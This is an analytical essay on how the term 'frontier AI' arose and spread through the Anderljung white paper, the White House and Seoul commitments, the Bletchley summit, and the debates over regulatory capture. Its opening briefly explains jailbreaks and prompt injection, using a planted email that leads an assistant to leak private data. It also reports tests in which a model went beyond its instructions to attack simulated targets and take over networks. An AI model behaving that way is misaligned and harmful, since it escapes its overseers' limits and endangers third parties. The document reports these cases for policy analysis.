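Anderljung and colleagues regarded reliable control of powerful models as a largely unsolved technical problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. In another attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. For instance, an innocent-looking email might contain text that makes an AI assistant send out the recipient's private data.

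Even a perfectly obedient model would not prevent misuse, because many requests are harmless or harmful depending on who makes them. A company and a propagandist might both ask for the same persuasive text. The developer usually can't tell them apart, and any rule strict enough to stop the propagandist will also hinder the company.

Newer evidence suggests that control remains difficult. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reported that the model went beyond its instructions and attacked simulated outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. As in the December tests, the safeguards designed to block such behaviour were off, so the results show what the model attempts, not how well the safeguards work.

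This premise applies to nearly every foundation model, since people jailbreak weak models as well as strong ones. It supports separate rules for frontier models only because their failures could do far more damage.

### How quickly models spread

In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run. Many people who could not afford to build such a model could therefore misuse one if they obtained it. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how quickly models and their capabilities had spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the weights on public websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Other groups usually reproduced or improved on a new result within one or two years.

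The LLaMA leak is the paper's best evidence of proliferation, because outsiders obtained the actual model. The other examples are weaker. The paper counts Google's Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced that model. But Google kept Gopher closed, so the capability had spread to another large company and not to criminals. In a footnote, the paper also acknowledges later research suggesting that cheap imitations like Stanford's don't match the original model's capabilities.

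More recent figures support the premise overall. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in its cyber tests. It has since measured smaller gaps, but it warned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps as quickly.

Rapid spread is also a problem for the proposal. If other developers can match a dangerous model within a year, rules for a few leading companies may only delay the danger. The authors could reply that the delay is valuable because software companies can use it to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. For this reason, they suggested that developers hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until they can show that release is safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until there is a fix. They still considered the open release of less capable models an important public good.

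### Self-regulation and the rules proposed instead

Anderljung and colleagues gave less support for the fourth premise than for the others. They thought voluntary standards could set a baseline for later laws, but mostly asserted that such standards would not be enough. Their underlying reason, a familiar one in economics, is that a company gains from releasing a product, while other people bear much of the harm if it causes a disaster.

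OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence for both sides. The company had a written threshold for danger, said publicly that the model might have reached it, and increased its testing of safeguards. AISI also tested the model before its release. But OpenAI wrote the threshold itself and could change it.

The white paper proposed three "building blocks" for government oversight. The first was a process for developing safety standards, involving AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, and consumer representatives. The second was visibility for regulators, who would learn through mandatory disclosures, audits and whistleblower protections what companies were building. The third was a way to make companies comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification to a regulator that could fine companies or, in serious cases, bar them from the market.

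The strictest option in "Frontier AI Regulation" was licensing. A company might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, as drug companies need approval to sell a medicine. It might also need one to develop the model, because even an unreleased model could cause harm if thieves stole it or the company used it internally. The paper compared this to the special certificates the United States requires for experimental aircraft. It said licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. It also acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences.

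Under the proposed safety standards, developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it could be controlled. Outside experts would check the results, and the level of risk would determine how the developer could release the model.

| Assessed risk | Example from the white paper | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release it without extra limits under frontier rules |
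| None found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that can digest scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk groups and monitor use, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Check customers' identities, restrict uses and fine-tuning, and monitor closely |
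| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Don't release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra with cyber safeguards most resembles the third row. Whether a model like this belongs there or in the fourth row depends largely on how well its safeguards hold up against determined users. AISI's tests could not establish this because they were run with the safeguards off.

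After release, developers would repeat a lighter version of the assessment every few months and before large updates, and remain able to withdraw the model quickly. The paper suggested further standards for frontier models alone, such as assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next.

Toner and Fist agreed about visibility but thought it premature to require licences or particular safety tests. They argued that best practices were immature, government agencies lacked expertise, and heavy obligations would encourage companies to find ways around the definition. They gave the example of people who split large bank transactions because American banks must report those above $10,000. Their preferred first step was a register of large models, listing details such as training compute and test results. The disagreement was mainly about timing,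 since Anderljung and colleagues also warned that rushed rules could lock in bad standards and that a regulator without enough expertise would be open to capture by industry.

### Would it be enough to regulate uses?

The main alternative to a separate class was to regulate what people do with AI. Many existing and proposed rules took this approach, with special requirements for settings such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The British government also said in 2023 that the risks of AI depended mainly on the context in which people used it.

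There are good reasons to regulate AI by use. A medical regulator knows far more about patients than an AI developer does, and can judge whether a tool is safe in a particular clinic. It can also deal with a harmful tool that runs on an old or simple model. Anderljung and colleagues' point about persuasive text supports this approach too, because the people closest to the use can see context that the developer can't.

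Supporters of regulating frontier models argued that rules about use work best when the regulator can identify the user. A regulator can find a hospital and threaten its licence, but it has no such power over a criminal gang that uses a model to break into the hospital's computers, which is already illegal. Rules about use would also come too late if someone stole a dangerous model before its release. For risks like these, the developer may be the only party that a government can reach in time.

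The AISI results make this reply stronger than it was in 2023, because they concern an ability useful to people who ignore rules. But the reply also depends on there being few developers. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that if millions of people could afford to create frontier models, governments might do better to regulate use and defend against attacks. They favoured some defences in any case, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

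The two approaches are compatible. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current AI systems, and that frontier rules would "complement and bolster" those efforts. Some of their proposals, such as outside audits and incident reporting, would be useful for ordinary models too. Toner and Fist wrote that frontier regulation would cover only a small fraction of the policy problems that AI creates. They noted that algorithmic discrimination and job loss, for example, don't come mainly from the most advanced systems. They said the same of disinformation, although Anderljung and colleagues had listed a highly persuasive form of it among the dangers that could make a model "frontier".

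## How companies and governments adopted the term, July 2023 to May 2024

In the eleven months after Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper, the White House, the British government, 28 countries and most of the leading AI companies adopted the word "frontier" for the AI they wanted to make safe. Few kept the white paper's definition, which was based on whether a model could be dangerous. Most instead defined the term by whether a model was as good as the best models of the day.

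### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, fifteen days after the white paper, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Three are general promises to share information, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The other five concern particular models. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated images and audio, and publish reports on what each model could do.

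These five promises applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, with DALL-E 2 as the equivalent for image generation. The promises therefore covered no model in use at the time. Fist (2023), who co-wrote the white paper, agreed that more powerful models were an important category to regulate, but pointed out that a company could release a new model as capable as GPT-4 that the commitments would not cover.

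The date of the comparison is also unclear. If "current" meant July 2023, these five promises would cover every model better than GPT-4, including those that later became ordinary. If it meant the day of each release, the threshold would rise whenever a better model came out, and the promises would not cover a new model that was second-best in the world.

The White House commitments covered models more powerful than their predecessors. Companies agreed to test whether a model made it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it could help with cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself. They also agreed to test for bias and discrimination. The commitments applied even if nobody suspected a model of posing any of these risks.

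The companies did not promise to act on the results in any particular way, either. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments did not explain how red-teaming should affect the decision to release a model. The companies also did not say how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights. They already disagreed about this, since Meta had published the weights of some of its most advanced models and most of the others were reluctant to do the same.

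The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations.

### The Frontier Model Forum

One of the eight commitments was to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards on "frontier AI safety". Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they were founding one, the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders.

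The four companies' joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined "frontier models" as large machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing ..." and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The second requirement excluded image generators, which the White House had included. Otherwise the two definitions were similar, and neither mentioned danger.

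Membership was open to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. Read literally, this would have excluded every organisation, including the founders, because a model that has been deployed is already an existing model. The founders presumably meant companies that kept producing new leading models. The Forum's later definition, which compares a model with those in wide use for at least a year, is closer to that meaning.

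The Forum's founders planned to support safety research, identify best practices, build a public library of tests, and set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be…* (Confino, 2023) described the Forum as a trade organisation that would try to craft new regulations, and perhaps "the first true A.I. lobby". These accounts are compatible, because a regulator without much expertise of its own would probably begin with the best practices the industry had written down.

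### Britain changes the name, then the definition

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for an expert taskforce on AI, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

On 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth explained the new name in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), his first progress report. He expected AI to increase the threat of cyberattacks as it got better at writing software, and of biological weapons as it got better at modelling biology. The taskforce would test for such risks so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework". When Hogarth arrived in June, the department housing the taskforce had one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, according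 to Hogarth, the team had more than 50 years' combined experience, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it deep access to their models.

The new name came with a definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to "severely threaten public safety and global security", as UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) reported. Nerlich traced this wording to a GovAI blog post of 10 July, in which Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager summarised the white paper. The white paper mentioned only "severe risks to public safety", but the blog post included "global security" and matches the rest of the government's sentence almost word for word.

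The government's first definition of frontier AI therefore came from researchers at a think tank, though OpenAI had published the paper they were summarising. The definition also suited the taskforce, whose advisers included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement to Parliament on 19 September, ministers still said the taskforce's name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could pose significant risks to public safety and global security.

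Six days later the government introduced its forthcoming summit in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition no longer required that a model could be dangerous.

The government said this definition built on several that companies and civil society groups were already using, but didn't name them. The wording is very close to the Frontier Model Forum's. Both definitions require that a model "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and both compare its capabilities with those "present in" the most advanced models. The most important difference is that the British definition adds the words "match or". GPT-4 did not meet the Forum's definition in September 2023 because it did not exceed the best existing models, but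 it met the British definition because it was one of them.

Officials may have reached this wording without copying the Forum, and they had a practical reason to change the definition. If frontier AI meant AI that could severely threaten the public, the summit's hosts would have had to say which models those were, and Anderljung and colleagues doubted that any existed yet. The new definition let the hosts discuss ChatGPT without claiming that it posed such a threat. It also clarified which companies to approach. The government wrote its guidance for the summit, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, for "a very small number of AI organisations at the cutting edge". Six companies published their safety policies before the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

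### What the summit would and would not discuss

The government was still holding the summit because of AI's dangers. In its introduction to the summit, it said it believed the most dangerous capabilities lay at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, in some cases, in narrow systems built for a specific task. In October it published a discussion paper, also called *Frontier AI*, with a diagram that sorted AI models by whether they were general or narrow and by how capable or potentially harmful they were.

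| | High capability or potential for harm | Lower capability or potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| **General models** | In scope: frontier AI, such as the most advanced language models | Out of scope: foundation models behind the frontier |
| **Narrow models** | In scope: models with dangerous capabilities, such as some used in bioengineering | Out of scope: low-risk systems |

The diagram included general models if they were among the best, and narrow models if they could do serious harm. The summit would therefore cover a specialised biology model that could help someone design a pathogen, but not a chatbot somewhat behind GPT-4 that could give equally useful help. This made sense only if general models behind the frontier were not yet dangerous, an assumption that was reasonable in 2023 but would become weaker each year.

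The discussion paper covered only general models. It left out AlphaFold, the protein model, and DALL·E 3, OpenAI's newest image generator, because neither could perform a wide enough variety of tasks. The term was still unsettled, however, and DALL·E 3 would presumably have fallen under the White House commitments, which covered any image generator more powerful than DALL-E 2. A week after the summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed DALL·E 3 and another image generator, Midjourney, as frontier AI alongside ChatGPT and Claude in *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*.

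The government also limited the summit's focus to two kinds of harm. The first was misuse, such as a criminal using AI to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and the second was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against people's intentions. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international forums and national policy. Some researchers and campaigners protested that this agenda was too narrow.

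### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The 28 countries represented and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand was listed as a confirmed attendee but did not join the declaration until October 2024.

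The countries agreed that "particular safety risks" arise at the "frontier" of AI, a word they put in quotation marks. They used the British definition of the frontier, highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, but added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The declaration therefore counted dangerous narrow models as part of frontier AI, while the British diagram had placed them next to it.

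The resulting sentence is hard to interpret because its final phrase, "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models," seems to apply to narrow AI as well. A model that only designs proteins can't match GPT-4 at most tasks, so the drafters may have meant that narrow AI should match the best models of its own kind. Or they may have meant the comparison only for general models. A court would have to decide this if the sentence were in a statute, but it mattered little in the declaration because no company's duties depended on it.

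The countries resolved to identify shared risks and develop policies based on them, but they agreed to no binding rules and accepted that their approaches might differ. They also affirmed that developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems have a particularly strong responsibility for testing them. This phrase combined the two senses of "frontier" by describing systems that were both ahead of others and dangerous. The countries were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology and about the amplification of disinformation, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also covered matters outside the summit's main agenda, including bias, privacy and the use of AI in housing, employment and justice.

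The government's list of confirmed attendees at the summit has 46 organisations under academia and civil society and 40 in a group made up mainly of companies. The companies included the main American developers, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Alibaba and Tencent from China. The Frontier Model Forum, founded three months earlier, attended in its own right. GovAI also attended, as did organisations better known for their work on harms from AI already in use, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

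A smaller group met on the second day. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed the testing of new models with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models, both before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Neither China nor any Chinese company was listed as a participant, so China was not part of the testing plan, although it had accepted a common description of frontier AI.

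### From taskforce to institute

On the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Hogarth remained chair, and the taskforce's researchers formed the core of the new staff. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the need continued.

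The government had dropped "frontier" from the institute's name. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called both "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" contested terms and used them loosely for the cutting edge of the technology. Over the previous eight weeks, the government had defined frontier AI first by its danger and then by comparison with other models. The institute would study highly capable general-purpose models, as well as narrow ones with a high potential for harm. The government said it would try to define its terms more clearly before responding to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper.

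A loose definition was workable because the institute had no legal powers over the models it studied. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the institute was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and it depended on companies for access to their models. It could also look at more kinds of harm than the summit had, and its planned tests covered biased outputs, invasions of privacy and effects on democracy as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

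### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. On its opening day, 21 May, the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They listed them in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East…*:

- **From North America:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
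- **From Asia and the Middle East:** G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai
- **From Europe:** Mistral AI

Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, welcomed the commitments in a statement about the promise of "Artificial General Intelligence", so "frontier AI" had not fully replaced the older term even among the signatories.

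The companies kept the British definition almost unchanged. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces their commitments, which define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose "models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced models. The word "systems" extended the definition to products built around a model, such as agents. The definition again excluded narrow AI, which the countries at Bletchley had included.

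Under this definition, a signatory at the front of the field would have to apply the commitments to each new flagship model, while one whose best model was well behind would have promised very little, because nothing it made would count as frontier AI.

For models that did qualify, the companies promised more than they had at the White House. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it measured severe risks, such as misuse by criminals. The framework would set thresholds at which those risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and describe how the company would keep risks below those levels. Each company also promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. At least on paper, this linked test results to release decisions, a link Ee and O'Brien had found missing ten months earlier.

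The Seoul commitments were centrally concerned with danger, but they defined frontier models by capability. If a model was capable enough to qualify, its developer then had to assess how dangerous it was. Under the white paper's approach, a regulator would have needed some reason to think a model could be dangerous before frontier rules applied. The Seoul approach avoided the need to predict danger before anyone had tested the model.

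It also left the hardest decision, where to set the thresholds, to each company, which would take advice from governments "as appropriate". A company could have kept its promise by setting a threshold that no model would ever reach. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called the position of the thresholds and the adequacy of the safeguards "absolutely crucial", but conceded that it is hard to write commitments about either. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

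Many of the companies later published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, compares twelve of these frameworks, including those of Naver, G42, Meta and Microsoft. The common elements it lists include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting deployment. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes such frameworks as typically limited to a narrow set of "severe and irreversible" risks. Companies had thus written a version of the white paper's idea of danger into their own policies, where they could revise it.

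Governments had no common thresholds to offer instead. On the summit's second day, ministers agreed for the first time to develop some, according to the British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They would try to define when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks if there were no safeguards, for example by helping someone obtain biological or chemical weapons or by enabling the model to evade human oversight. Both examples had been in the white paper. The ministers hoped to discuss proposals at the next summit, in France, which was also the companies' deadline for publishing their own thresholds.

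## The objection that the term helps large developers and hides present harms

The term "frontier AI" drew criticism as soon as companies and governments adopted it. Some critics said that rules for frontier models would protect the large companies that already build them. Others said that talk about future models was drawing attention away from software already used in hiring, lending and policing. A few disliked the word "frontier" because it makes AI development sound like the settlement of empty land. Critics often combine these complaints, but each needs different evidence, since frontier rules could harm competition without drawing attention away from present harms.

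### Protection for the companies already at the frontier

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules to its own advantage. Suspicion of it arose partly because company staff had helped define the category. Four days after the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published a reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He pointed out that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors, but his main argument did not depend on those connections.

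Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can make one that is impossible to misuse. He argued that a government insisting on safe models would have to keep the models themselves from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff would still have the full model, which they could study, fine-tune and use to build better ones. If AI became as powerful as the white paper warned, a few companies would have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to supervise them. Licensing would strengthen that advantage, since a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one. Howard thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

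Howard overstated what the white paper proposed. It would have let developers release a model without extra limits if tests found no severe risk, and it didn't require that models be impossible to misuse. His description is fair for models found to be dangerous, because the developer would keep something that everyone else was denied. Anderljung and colleagues thought this concentration of power might be justified for the most dangerous models, whereas Howard thought people would be safer if everyone had access, because most would use powerful models to create and protect.

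Howard also called the attempt to control models "pointless and ineffective", since thieves can copy the weights and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train new models. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of a lasting monopoly, because if models spread that easily, the licensed companies would soon lose their advantage. He answered that rich organisations and thieves would get restricted models, while people who obeyed the law would not.

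*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that as training gets cheaper, a government could enforce licences only by watching data centres more and more closely. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that training an image-recognition model to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also gave the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, which was trained on 384 graphics processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At $1.44 an hour, the lowest cloud price in the essay, this would cost about $800,000. They thought that licensing only the largest training runs might be more feasible, but that it would gain a few years at most.

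They expected harm during those years. If thousands of apps rely on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, a person it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

The usual reply is that small developers would not need a licence. The white paper's example threshold implied a training run costing around $100 million, more than a hundred times as much as Falcon's. The state laws that followed are also milder than licensing, and California's strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. New York replaced parts of its definition with California's language in March 2026, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), an article for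 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

This answers the objection for now, but Kapoor and Narayanan's point about falling costs makes the exemption hard to maintain. If developers can reach a dangerous level of capability with less and less compute, a regulator who wants to cover dangerous models has to keep lowering the threshold, as the white paper suggested, and smaller developers will then come under the rules. If the regulator leaves the threshold alone, smaller developers stay exempt even when their models are dangerous. California's revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties however cheap training becomes, even if one of them builds something dangerous.

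Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies to help smaller organisations with the cost of compliance. They also wrote that regulation can make incumbents more powerful even when the regulator has enough expertise, and that governments should design rules to prevent this. In a footnote, they suggested measures including "cooling off" periods before former regulators could work for the companies they had overseen, and rotating staff between jobs within the agency.

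Howard preferred to regulate uses of AI and hold users liable for harm. This approach may not be easier on small developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that rules on use can burden developers as much as rules on models, and often more, because customers facing high compliance costs may not adopt AI. A hospital required to document every AI tool would probably feel safer buying from a large supplier with a legal department.

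### Motives on both sides

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction out of self-interest. He told an Australian newspaper that they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reported. According to Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

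Many supporters of frontier rules had no such business to protect. Of the white paper's 24 authors, 15 listed no affiliation with an AI developer and did not work on the paper as a contractor for one. This count doesn't rule out influence, because a person can depend on a company's money without being on its payroll, as Howard's remark about investors suggests. But university researchers and think-tank staff have no obvious reason to protect OpenAI from competition.

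Both camps included people with and without a commercial interest in the outcome. Among the critics, LeCun's employer gave away the weights of its models and stood to lose from rules against doing so. In 2023 Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. More than 1,800 people signed it, including LeCun, three people from the French developer Mistral AI, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Ng, who signed under the name of his investment firm, AI Fund. But Narayanan also signed, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power.

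The "open" developers are not all small either, since they include Meta, one of the largest companies in the world. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West found that companies often used "open" more as an aspiration or a marketing term than as a technical description. West worked at AI Now, so the institute's staff were sceptical of large companies on both sides of the argument.

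A warning can benefit the company that gives it and still be correct. In 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open-source competitors, The Decoder reported. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy. Within about a year, British government tests had shown models taking over simulated company networks without human help. Those tests make it harder to dismiss such warnings as a sales tactic, though they don't show that Anthropic's account of the attack was right or that its motives were pure.

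### Strict rules or weak ones?

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and the researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured yet. When describing what capture might look like, the majority feared rules that were too weak or absent more than the strict rules that Howard and LeCun had in mind. They mentioned companies' attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

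A narrow definition of "frontier" could also serve large developers by exempting their existing products from rules, as the White House commitments of 2023 did when they covered only models more powerful than those already in use. A company that wants this exemption will support the category and argue for a high threshold, while one that wants to keep rivals out will prefer a threshold low enough to cover them. Critics need to say which strategy they suspect, because the two call for different laws.

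In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, making it the most common answer. In ten, they named influence through academics and think tanks. Both findings fit the history of the term, which company staff and researchers developed together. The sample was small, however, and the interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier law. Experts can also see that a company influenced the agenda without knowing whether the resulting policy was worse.

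By 2026 the companies' leaders were asking for regulation in writing. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had set out:

| | Model for the new body | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air travel | A federal agency could block a model's release from the start |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision | An industry-funded body would review models voluntarily at first, and could later control access to the market |
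| Altman | The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate | An international forum led by the United States would certify countries, companies and safety standards |

All three men wanted outside testing before release, but only for a small class of frontier models. Axios noted that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". Howard's objection is therefore more relevant to these proposals than to the laws that states have passed. Hassabis's plan looks the most exposed to capture, because the companies under review would pay for the reviewer. Amodei's plan gives the government the most control, but it is also the closest to the licence that critics feared in 2023, because it would let the government block releases.

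Large companies may sometimes support a good rule, so their support doesn't prove capture. For Wei and colleagues, capture requires both a policy that harms the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. To confirm the objection, a researcher could look for a frontier requirement that did little for safety and that smaller developers could not afford, then for records showing that a leading company had pressed for it. Lobbying over the details of state bills would be better evidence than chief executives' essays. Another sign would be small or open developers abandoning large training runs after a law took effect while the biggest companies continued theirs, provided that rising costs did not explain the difference. None of the critics discussed here has produced such evidence, and in 2023 they could not have, because there were no frontier laws to study.

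### Harm from systems already in use

The complaint about attention was strongest in Britain, just before the Bletchley summit. In the post that credited OpenAI with coining the term, Stilgoe called the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary" and said people's "actual hopes and fears" deserved more attention. Nerlich also quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, who said that many systems used in policing, the courts, job interviews and airports were inaccurate and prejudiced against women, disabled people and people of colour. He said that looking for risks that might never exist distracted from these problems.

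On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data organised it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, the main American trade union federation, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems" built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that millions of people were already being harmed. Their examples included workers fired by an algorithm, people profiled for loans by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited methods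 of predicting crime.

The signatories also objected to the choice of invitees, saying that the government had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI and involved civil society only selectively. Some signatories, including AI Now, did attend. The TUC complained that unions had been denied proper representation.

Britain could have dealt with some of these problems without an international summit, but it was easier for ministers to host a discussion of future models than to give up tools their police forces used. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said British public bodies were already using AI and automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale". As the summit opened, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called on the government to stop using mass surveillance systems in its own country.

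*Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (2025), by Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, lists dozens of automated systems in use in the United States. They include software that scans job applications; COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending; nH Predict, which the insurer UnitedHealth uses in coverage decisions; and systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits. Some retailers use algorithms to set personalised prices. Rules for frontier models would do little about most of these systems, because none of them has to be anywhere near the frontier to deprive someone of a job or medical care. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a person in a mental health crisis may well run on a frontier model, but that harm is not the sort of catastrophe that frontier laws define.

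The critics were right that the British government had deliberately left discrimination and job losses off the summit's main agenda. Stilgoe and the letter's signatories objected to the government's priorities, and they could be right about those even if no other programme lost time or money. The stronger claim is that concern about frontier risks displaces concern about present ones. It is much harder to show that the summit's agenda led anyone to do less about discrimination or job losses elsewhere.

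### What the survey experiments tested

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested one version of this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

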